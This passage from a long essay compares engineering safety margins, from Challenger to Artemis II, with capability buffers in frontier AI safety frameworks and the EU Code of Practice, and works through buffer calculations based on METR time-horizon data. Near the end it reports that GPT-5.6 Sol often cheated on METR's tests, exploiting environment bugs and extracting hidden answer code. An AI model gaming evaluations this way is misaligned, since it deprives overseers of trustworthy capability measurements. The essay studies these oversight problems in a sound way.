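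Vaughan's explanation accounts for most of the history, because NASA had come to accept both faults long before the final decisions. Schedule pressure helps explain why managers did not reconsider when they had a last chance.

### Artemis II and the value of one success

NASA faced a similar decision after Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2022. The Orion capsule landed safely, but charred material had broken away from its heat shield in more than 100 places. NASA concluded that gas had built up inside the material and cracked it, and reproduced the effect in ground tests. It kept the same type of shield for Artemis II, the first crewed flight, and changed the return path to limit the heating conditions that had caused the cracks. NASA also pointed out that the Artemis I cabin had stayed at a comfortable temperature. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had worked on heat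 shields, objected publicly that NASA still did not understand the cracking well enough to predict it.

The Artemis II crew returned safely in 2026. NASA had a better case for flying than it had before Challenger, because it had tested an explanation for the heat shield damage on Artemis I and changed the conditions that seemed to cause it. The cabin temperature on Artemis I was much weaker evidence, since it showed only that the damage would not have killed a crew on that flight.

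One safe flight is weak evidence about the risk of the next. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 10, a single flight would still succeed nine times out of ten. Even a long run of successes can mislead. Feynman cites 121 failures in nearly 2,900 solid-rocket flights, or about 1 in 25, whereas NASA's managers put the shuttle's risk at 1 in 100,000. With a 1 in 25 risk on every flight, the shuttle would still have had a 38% chance of completing the 24 flights before the Challenger disaster without a loss.

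The condition of the returned shield is a better test of the engineers' explanation for the lost material than the safe landing. If the amount that breaks away matches what they predicted before the flight, they have some reason to trust the explanation, but if much more breaks away, they should doubt it even though the crew came home.

### Who can waive a limit, and on what evidence

The person who grants a waiver should not also be responsible for the schedule. Mulloy could waive his own launch constraint without telling the officials above him. According to the journalist Graham Warwick, the head of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances", and the board recommended an independent engineering authority. Independent reviewers also need to do their own analysis. The board found that the shuttle's safety staff frequently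 accepted critical risks without supporting evidence.

Organisations also need to set limits before they are under pressure to launch. Mulloy could call 53 °F a new limit because NASA had never set one for the O-rings. A limit may still need to change when engineers learn more, but anyone who wants to relax it should have to explain what caused the damage, not just count the flights that survived it.

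Finally, those who want to proceed should have to show that it is safe. Under that rule, Boisjoly's lack of data at 31 °F would have been a reason to wait. The rule will cause some unnecessary delays, and nobody can prove that a launch is perfectly safe, so the organisation has to decide beforehand what evidence is enough. It should also record who agreed. The Los Angeles Times article *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* quotes a complaint from the 1986 hearings that too many people had said "maybe" or declined to vote.

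These protections can weaken again. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that, despite the changes after Challenger, NASA had not fixed the causes of its institutional failure. After Columbia, NASA gave engineers more independence and redesigned the tank's ramp area, but the next shuttle, in July 2005, shed a large piece of foam from another part of the tank. BTW Media reports that NASA paused and made further design changes before flying again.

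## Capability buffers in AI safety frameworks and the EU code

NASA had never set a minimum launch temperature for the shuttle's O-rings. Several AI developers have tried to avoid that mistake by publishing rules for what they will do as a model approaches a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such rules in September 2023. Its original *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023) also set the size of its buffer at a factor of 6.

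### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic promised to pause training whenever a model's capabilities exceeded what the company's safeguards could handle. But thorough tests take time, so a model in training could pass a threshold before anyone noticed. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to give a warning at a capability level somewhat below the one that concerned it. It planned to repeat them after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better methods. For example, if a new technique improves a model as much as twice the computation would, effective compute doubles. The company also planned to test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools.

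Anthropic intended the warning to come at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Anthropic said it chose a factor of 6 because this was larger than the fourfold growth in effective compute between tests, which left time to finish testing. If a model only just avoided triggering the warning at one test, it would have two-thirds of the dangerous amount of effective compute by the next. It could then grow by another factor of 1.5 before becoming dangerous, while the testers finished their work.

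The policy also guarded against too large a buffer. If a warning proved to be more than a factor of 6 too early, Anthropic would write new tests, and its board would have to approve the change before training resumed. If a model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

The buffer was hard to apply because Anthropic measured it in compute but defined danger by what a model could do, such as completing half of a set of tasks that tested its ability to survive and copy itself without human help. To set the warning threshold correctly, testers had to know how a model with one-sixth of a dangerous model's compute would score. Engineers can make the equivalent calculation for a crack because they have a law for how cracks grow in the material, but Anthropic had no such law for dangerous skills.

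The buffer was also supposed to cover abilities that testers had underestimated, as well as growth during training, so Anthropic expected that it would seldom have to withdraw a released model. Yet most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed that year improved a model more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. The policy accounted for some of these gains separately, by counting a model as dangerous if known techniques could make it dangerous for less than 1% of its training cost. The sixfold buffer had to cover techniques that nobody had invented yet.

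### Three months become six

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the policy and published a list of where it had fallen short of the old one, which remains on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's latest tests had finished three days late because the teams wanted to improve their elicitation. The company extended the interval between tests to six months so testers would not have to rush. Unlike the waivers NASA granted under schedule pressure, this change was public and had a technical reason.

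The reason is good because a careful test after six months may reveal more than two hurried ones. But a longer interval between tests needs a larger buffer. If better tools and fine-tuning raise a model's ability by a factor of 1.5 in three months, the same rate of improvement raises it by a factor of 2.25 in six.

Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it could not confidently predict a buffer's size with its techniques. It had used observations and rough predictions instead. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

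The only buffer with a published size lasted about a year, and for part of that time Anthropic did not know whether the buffer existed. The Fern Hollow Bridge's 26-ton limit had the same weakness, although Anthropic found and disclosed its own problem.

### The 2026 rewrite

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. A complete rewrite in February 2026 separated what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect in July, explains that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company no longer promises unconditionally to delay development, but it still promises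 to do so if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

The July version does not state a buffer for its thresholds, either as a multiple of compute or in another form. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed them. Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for models significantly more capable than those already covered.

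GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, supports the change with reservations. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow, but warns that other developers may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic was also right to drop a numerical buffer that it could not measure, but the change makes outside scrutiny much harder. Outsiders could at least ask whether the company had kept to a factor of 6, and now they must judge whether its argument is strong enough.

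### A threshold met by expectation

One threshold in Anthropic's current policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Even without such a model, the threshold is met if Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the normal pace and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If effective compute normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at twice the pace.

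The word "expect" partly serves as a buffer because it lets the company act on a forecast before the acceleration shows up in its results, which arrive late. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

In August, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR's evaluators, who saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. That is 1.5% below the threshold, and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress that precisely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November,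 Zinner reports, Anthropic announced in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

METR calls this an "early warning" threshold, so presumably some margin separates it from catastrophe, though nobody has said how much. No earlier trigger provided a comparable margin before the threshold. If Anthropic had set one at, say, 1.5, the argument over the second decimal place would have mattered much less. The policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible.

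Acting on forecasts also makes the decision harder to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The forecast led Anthropic to declare the threshold met early, but a company could just as easily use an optimistic private forecast to delay the same decision.

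### Google's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without further protection. Its buffer is an alert threshold below each level, designed to go off if a model might reach that level before Google's next full assessment. The alert can draw on expert judgement as well as test results.

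Google can test its models more often or move its alert threshold if progress becomes too fast for what it calls its "safety buffer". Engineers schedule inspections for cracks in much the same way. Google has not published the growth rate it assumes or the size of the buffer.

The timing of the next assessment is also uncertain. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it, and repeats the assessment for a later version if that version's abilities have increased enough to undermine the case for its safety. A released model can improve without a new version, so Google tries to test models with the software and computation that people are likely to add. It acknowledges that outsiders may try much harder than it does to draw out dangerous abilities, and that its tests must therefore be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect such a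 large gap in effort.

When a model sets off an alert, Google investigates. If the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, Google may move the alert threshold. Whether this is safe depends on what the investigators have learned. Suppose they believe the critical level corresponds to a score of 100 on a test, the alert is set at 60, and a model scores 60. If they find that the critical level corresponds to 120, they can raise the alert to 80 and keep the same 40-point buffer. If they still believe it is 100, raising the alert to 80 cuts the buffer in half. The model looks far from the critical level in both cases, so Google should record which estimate changed.

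### When nobody can rule it out

OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a capability level because it could not rule out that it had. In 2025, it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer, with the safeguards for its "High" level of biological and chemical capability, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

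This rule creates a buffer as wide as the testers' uncertainty. Suppose a model scores 60 against a threshold of 100. If its true ability could be twice its score, it might be 120, and the developer has to add safeguards. If better testing shows that its true ability is at most 1.5 times its score, it can be no higher than 90, and the developer can release the model without them. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to improve their tests. It also requires those who want to proceed to show that doing so is safe, a requirement that Thiokol's engineers needed the night before Challenger's launch.

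The rule leaves developers to decide how much confidence they need to rule something out, and it covers only what the model can do now, not what it may be able to do in six months.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Because the trigger was an existing model, Anthropic did not have to estimate the distance to the threshold before acting. This seems a good approach when a developer can rank its models' capabilities more reliably than it can measure them.

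### The safety margin in the EU Code

The European Union requires a margin but leaves its size to developers. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. It applies to the most advanced models and was drafted on the assumption that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for such models since August 2026.

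Under Measure 4.1, developers divide each risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. Developers then decide whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin" that takes account of three kinds of uncertainty:

| Source of uncertainty | The Code's examples |
|---|---|
| The risk itself | The model becomes more capable after the assessment |
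| The assessment | Testers fail to bring out the model's full ability, or similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past |
| The safeguards | Somebody gets round them, switches them off or subverts them |

This list is better than those most engineering codes give for their own factors, and it should prevent the kind of dispute aircraft engineers have had over what their 1.5 safety factor covers. The reference to past accuracy is particularly useful. A developer could compare its conclusions about each earlier model at release with what people later got that model to do, much as NASA compared early mass estimates with the mass at launch.

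A single number would also be hard to set because the items on the list may need different units. Growth in ability might be measured in hours of skilled work, and the weakness of safeguards in the share of attacks that get through. Three separate allowances would be easier to check than one combined margin, in which a developer could count on the same reserve twice.

Measure 4.2 gives the margin practical effect by allowing developers to proceed only if they have found the risk acceptable. If they can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, they must act before proceeding, for example by restricting access, strengthening safeguards or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risk again.

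Measure 7.2 requires developers to send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the safety margins they used, before putting a model on the market. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which an engineer would recognise as limits on a design's validity. For instance, a developer might write that its conclusion assumes nobody runs the model with more than a certain amount of computation per task.

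The European Commission gives no figure and asks only that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk". This is defensible, because a required factor would mean little while developers use different tests, just as the German aircraft factor of 1.8 meant little without the load it multiplied. But a developer can choose a small margin and defend it at length. The AI Office will receive the margins of every developer that signs the code. If it compares them with what later happened to the models, it could eventually calibrate a common standard to existing practice, as the American building-code committees did. For some time, though, it will have at most a few dozen models to learn from.

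### Who can change the buffer

| Rule | Unit | Size | Basis | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Effective compute | 6 times | Larger than the fourfold gap between tests | The board, after consulting a trust |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Pace of AI progress, for the research threshold | None stated | Forecasts count as well as results | The board, in consultation with the trust |
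| Google, April 2026 | Test results and expert judgement | None stated | Possible growth before the next assessment | Google |
| OpenAI's "cannot rule out" practice | None | As wide as the uncertainty | Doubt counts against release | OpenAI |
| European Commission, Code of Practice | Each developer chooses | "Appropriate" | Growth, testing errors and weak safeguards | Each developer, which must tell the AI Office |

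In every row, the organisation that wants to release the model has a large say in the buffer. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it and also make release decisions. The board must approve the changes and consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help oversee the company. That is a stronger check than NASA had on its booster manager. The trust is only consulted on policy changes, but since April 2026 it has also had the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports, and it must approve the reviewers.

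Moving a threshold changes the buffer, just as moving the trigger does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists thresholds updated since the previous report for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic publishes each change, which lets outsiders object. The EU Code also requires developers to record how and why they changed their framework, and to give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

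### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability buffer can stay the same while the danger grows. If 50 people a year seriously try to use a model to cause a disaster, 2% of them get past its safeguards, and the model's help then gives each of those a 1% chance of success, the expected number of disasters is 50 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.01 a year. If someone then publishes a reliable way around the safeguards and 40% get through, the expected number rises 20-fold to 0.2 a year, although the model is no more capable than before.

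A risk threshold, such as a maximum of 0.01 disasters a year, would reflect the change. But every number in the calculation is a guess, so Koessler and colleagues recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds for now. The EU Code requires capability tiers for the main risks and lets developers add risk estimates to them. Developers must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but a description such as "moderate" is enough.

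Anthropic and Google similarly use capability thresholds to decide when to look more closely, then judge the remaining risk to decide whether to go ahead. A buffer below the capability threshold gives them time to make that judgement but does not make it more cautious.

Both companies may also take competitors into account. Google may judge that releasing a model adds little risk if similar models are already available with few protections. Anthropic requires approval from its board and the trust when such a comparison is a major factor in a decision to proceed, and says it will still report the absolute risk. The comparison makes sense for a single company, because withholding one model does little if an attacker can use another. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one will set the acceptable level of risk, though reporting the absolute risk would at least make that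 change visible.

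## Calculating a capability buffer with engineering methods

Only Anthropic's original policy specified a numerical buffer. METR advises evaluators to add a safety margin for future improvements, and the EU Code calls for an "appropriate" one, but neither gives a size. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) explains that safety engineers in mature fields can sometimes look up acceptable thresholds in an approved technical standard, but developers of general-purpose AI cannot do this. A developer therefore has to calculate its own buffer. The calculation below is an illustration, and its result is not a recommended value.

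### A buffer below a 16-hour threshold

Suppose a developer sets its capability threshold at a 16-hour time horizon at a 50% success rate. It assesses its newest model every six months, and the time horizons of its successive models double every four months. It allows a factor of 2 for measurement error and 1.5 for under-elicitation, which is testers' failure to bring out all of a model's ability.

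Six months is one and a half doublings, so the horizon could grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or 2.83, before the next assessment. Multiplying the three allowances gives

buffer = 2.83 × 2 × 1.5 ≈ 8.5

trigger = 16 hours ÷ 8.5 ≈ 1.9 hours

The developer would have to act once a model's measured horizon reached 1.9 hours.

This assumes that both errors are at their worst at the same time. If they are independent, that is unlikely, and engineers would combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Ratios first have to be converted into doublings. A factor of 2 is one doubling and a factor of 1.5 is 0.58 of a doubling, so the combined error is

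√(1² + 0.58²) ≈ 1.16 doublings, or a factor of 2.2

The buffer falls to 6.3 and the trigger rises to 2.5 hours. Growth stays outside the square root because the developer expects it, just as spacecraft engineers expect their designs to gain mass.

Independence means that a large error of one kind does not make a large error of the other kind more likely. This may not hold, because testers in a hurry might both run too few tasks and put too little work into their prompts. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the trigger would be 2.2 hours.

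A second problem is that poor elicitation only makes a model look weaker, while measurement error can shift its score in either direction. If a developer knows that its testers usually miss a third of a model's horizon, it should multiply every score by 1.5 and use the square root only for the remaining scatter. Until the developer has checked how good its elicitation is, multiplying all three factors is the better default.

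### The growth rate

The growth allowance depends heavily on the period used to estimate it. METR (2026) recalculated its time horizons in January with a larger set of tasks and found doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With everything else unchanged, these give:

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Trigger, all factors multiplied | Trigger, errors combined by square root |
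|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1.9 times | 2.8 hours | 3.8 hours |
| 131 days | 2.6 times | 2.0 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Four months | 2.8 times | 1.9 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 89 days | 4.1 times | 1.3 hours | 1.7 hours |

The 89-day estimate covers the shortest period, and METR gave no confidence interval for it. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* argues that the fast pace will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of spending on computation. The forecast may be right, but if a developer shrank its buffer because of it and the slowdown didn't come, the buffer could be too small.

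### Is a factor of 2 enough for measurement error?

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval for each horizon. The upper end matters most for a buffer, which has to protect against models that are stronger than they look. The first three rows below come from METR's January results, and the last comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ estimate |
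|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

A factor of 2 is about right near the 1.9-hour trigger, but much too small near the threshold. METR has few tasks that the strongest models cannot complete, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A developer could therefore tell fairly well whether a model had reached 1.9 hours, but not whether it had reached 16, which is a good reason to set the trigger well below the threshold. The more recent *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

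The intervals also leave out some errors. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Such an error would do little harm if the developer chose its threshold by looking at scores on the same tasks, because the score and the threshold would shift together. But if the developer chose 16 hours because of what a real attacker could do in that time, it would need another allowance for this error.

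Different tasks can give very different horizons for the same model. *WeirdML Time Horizons* puts GPT-5 at 14.5 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 at 37.7 hours. These are three to four times METR's figures, although the doubling time of 4.8 months is similar to METR's. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. A threshold of 16 hours therefore means little unless the developer also names the test.

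Even a revision of one test can change when the developer has to act. Here is when the two triggers would have gone off, using METR's original tasks and its revised ones:

| Trigger | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 hours | August 2025 (Claude Opus 4.1) | April 2025 (o3) |
| 2.5 hours | November 2025 (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) | August 2025 (GPT-5) |

Revising the tasks moved the date by three or four months, about as much as changing how the errors are combined. On the revised tasks, o3 passed the lower trigger by only 7%. METR (2026) then corrected a modelling mistake in March. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less, so even the April date is uncertain.

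The choice of success rate also matters. A developer might prefer an 80% horizon because it cares about reliable performance, but METR (2026) explains that its curve doesn't fit easy and hard tasks separately, so a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. This makes the 80% horizon a poor warning of rising capability. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that the published 80% horizons are also about ten times too long, because they ignore how much difficulty varies between tasks of the same length.

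### A model that has already been released

For a single released model, the developer can leave out capability growth in successor models, but has to allow for everything people may do with the model before it goes out of use.

Extra computation can account for a large part of this. In the AISI results described earlier, one model's horizon rose sixfold, from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, when its token budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million.

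The evidence on scaffolding is more mixed. When METR changed its evaluation software, it ran five models on the same tasks with the old and new versions. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 with the new version, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. But METR was replacing its infrastructure, not looking for the strongest scaffold, so a factor of 1.5 may underestimate the gain that determined users could achieve.

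Neither comparison included fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues' 2023 review gives an early estimate of such gains, but it measures them in equivalent training computation, which can't be converted directly into hours.

Leaving fine-tuning out, and keeping the factor of 2 for measurement error, gives

16 hours ÷ (6 × 1.5 × 2) ≈ 0.9 hours, or 53 minutes

The calculation only illustrates the method, because it mixes AISI's 80% horizons on cyber tasks with METR's 50% horizons, which are mostly on software tasks. It still suggests that the original allowance of 1.5 for under-elicitation would be far too small if users could later afford 20 times as many tokens. A developer can limit this growth in capability by capping the tokens per task or refusing to offer fine-tuning, much as NASA restricted the Shuttle's flight path to limit loads, but only if it runs the model on its own computers and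 has not published the weights.

### Testing harder than users will

The developer can test the model with extra computation instead of guessing how much it will help. This would be a kind of proof test. AISI has come closest to trying it, by raising its token caps. Google's policy of testing with the tools people are likely to add is closer to a test at the expected load.

If the developer in the example tested with 50 million tokens, it could drop the factor of 6, and the trigger would rise from 53 minutes to 5.3 hours. AISI's model would pass either way, with a horizon of 40 minutes on the small budget or 4 hours on the large one. But a model that scored the same 40 minutes on the small budget and improved tenfold on the large one would pass the first test and fail the second, with a horizon of 6.7 hours. The factor of 6 assumes that every model gains as much as the one AISI measured.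 Testing with the large budget captures each model's actual gain, which is an advantage because AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computation.

The result is still weaker evidence than a proof test of steel, which shows that a surviving part cannot contain a crack above a certain size. A model that fails with 50 million tokens might succeed with the same number of tokens and a better prompt.

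### Giving old models new tools

The AI equivalent of the fast-ageing steel samples in a reactor vessel would be a model given the tools and budgets that ordinary users will have in a year or two.

What the heaviest AI users on a developer's own staff get its models to do may be an early sample of ordinary use. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The median had risen 62% in a month, and at that rate it would reach $23,000 in about five months. One month's growth is a poor guide, though, and the heavy users may be running more tasks rather than harder ones.

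A developer can't test a model with tools that don't exist yet, but it can run models from 2024 with the tools of 2026 and compare the results with those at release. This would give it the kind of growth record that NASA built up for spacecraft. The nearest published proposal is METR's outline of research on how much later improvements add to a model. In its January update, METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available and the oldest needed significant changes to the software. Developers have the weights of their own models, so they should find old models easier to rerun if they keep them in working order.

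### An allowance that shrinks with better evidence

A developer could reduce its allowance for measurement error as its tests improve, much as spacecraft engineers do with growth allowances. METR more than doubled its number of long tasks in January, and the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. If the developer in the first example used those ratios as its measurement factor, its trigger would rise from 51 minutes to 1.6 hours. The developer would therefore have a commercial reason to pay for better tests, since they would let it release stronger models without extra safeguards.

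The improvement lasted only until Claude Opus 4.6 appeared a few weeks later, when the ratio was 5.5. Engineers understand a spacecraft better as it approaches launch, but each new AI model brings back some of the uncertainty. The developer would have to restore the full allowance for every new model and reduce it only as evidence about that model came in. OpenAI's practice of adding safeguards when it cannot rule out a dangerous capability has a similar effect, but neither that practice nor the Anthropic and Google policies include a schedule like the ones in aerospace.

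### Setting the date of the next assessment

Engineers schedule inspections by the fastest crack growth they consider credible. For a developer, the longest safe gap between assessments is

gap = doublings allowed for growth × shortest credible doubling time − time needed for testing

The example allows one and a half doublings. METR says its evaluations usually take at least one to two weeks. With an 89-day doubling time and two weeks of testing, the gap should be no more than about 120 days, or four months instead of six.

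Growth may already be faster than that. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining AI research at Anthropic. METR found that the company's capability index, including unreleased models, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If time horizons had sped up equally from a doubling time of 131 days, they would now double every 69 days, and the gap between assessments would have to fall to about 89 days. At the top of the interval, they would double every 47 days, and the gap would have to fall to about 56 days.

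Testing more often is a better remedy than keeping the six-month gap between tests and lowering the trigger, to 51 minutes in the first case and 21 minutes in the second. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model could cross that whole range after a small improvement, so a trigger at 21 minutes would give less warning than calculated.

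Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. Naam argues that the company was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites economists who attribute much of the faster pace to spending and other inputs. The cause matters for predicting how long the acceleration will last, but the developer needs the shorter gap while it continues. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that if each model speeds up work on the next, developers have less time each round to check that a model is safe before it helps build its successor.

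Anthropic's 2023 policy tied its tests to growth in this way, and Google's policy allows this. The Air Force's rule of fitting two inspections into the growth period would be hard to follow at these speeds, because a developer with a 47-day doubling time would have to start a new assessment about every five weeks.

### The price of too large a buffer

At a four-month doubling time, a buffer of 8.5 means the developer acts about a year before its models reach the threshold. Six months of that covers growth between assessments, and the other six cover errors in measurement and elicitation. If the measurements were accurate and the elicitation good, the developer would have spent those last six months restricting a model, or paying for safeguards, before it needed to. Customers would lose useful work, such as security teams' use of the model to find weaknesses before attackers do. Staff who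 see several false alarms may take the next alarm less seriously.

The buffer may be larger than it looks if the test overestimates what models can do. Naam compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with records of real work at AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those for OpenAI's research tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. If the danger depended on that kind of work, a hidden factor of 33 would add about 20 months to the year of early action.

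Real work may be harder for AI because the tasks are less clearly defined and the people who do them already know the project. But some dangerous tasks resemble benchmark tasks. For example, someone breaking into a network can usually tell whether an attempt has worked and try again. The developer should decide which kind of task its threshold concerns before counting any of the factor of 33 as spare.

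A lower starting level doesn't remove the need for a growth allowance either. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March 2026 and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figures were 13% and 35%. Fitting a simple curve to each month's two results gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. Two results a month is very little data, and the same curves show much slower growth at 80% success, the rate Naam uses.

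The right size of buffer also depends on what the developer does when a model reaches the trigger. If the developer only repeats the test with a larger budget and starts preparing safeguards, a false alarm wastes a few weeks of work, and a buffer of 8.5 or even 12 is acceptable. If it halts training or withdraws a product, the same buffer could be very expensive. A developer could use the large buffer to decide when to retest and start preparing safeguards, and a smaller one, based on the more careful second test, to decide when to halt training or withdraw a product.

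## Where AI systems do not meet the conditions engineering margins rely on

The buffer in the worked example allowed a factor of 2 for errors in measuring a model's time horizon. In June 2026 METR published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was more than 20 times the lowest.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

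| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The top of the middle interval is more than five working years. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

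A buffer large enough to absorb this spread would be useless. Covering the range from 11.3 to 270 hours takes a factor of 24. If the developer in the worked example used a factor of 24 for measurement error instead of 2, its trigger would fall from 1.9 hours to about 9 minutes. By Lee's figures, GPT-4 could do 4-minute tasks in March 2023 and o1 could do 40-minute tasks in December 2024. The trigger would therefore have gone off by the end of 2024, and it could not distinguish between any of the leading models released since.

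How to score cheating on a test depends on which danger the threshold covers. If the threshold concerns breaking into computers, finding a flaw in the test environment is evidence of the relevant skill, so counting it as a failure understates the model's ability. But a model that finds the answer to an AI research task without working it out has not done the research, although it might have completed the task honestly if no shortcut had been available.

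METR still judged, from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. This was reasonable, since engineers also turn to other evidence when a test fails. But evaluators can't use a trend to detect a model that departs from it, and detecting such models is one of the main reasons to test. The benchmark scores also came from OpenAI, which wanted to release the model.

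Better tests would help more than a larger buffer. METR thinks that prompts and task wording affect how much models cheat, so changing them might reduce the cheating. METR had already warned in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models solved more of its tasks, and in November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, even though some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

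Such uneven results make it hard to express capability as a single number. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that computers score all the tasks in METR's original suite, that none of the tasks involve working with others, and that few of them punish mistakes. A developer could partly address the unevenness by keeping separate buffers for hacking and research, as engineers calculate separate margins for tearing and buckling in the same part. But a kilonewton is the same in both of the engineers' calculations, whereas an hour of coding and an hour of research judgement may represent very different levels of difficulty for a model.

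### What service experience supplied

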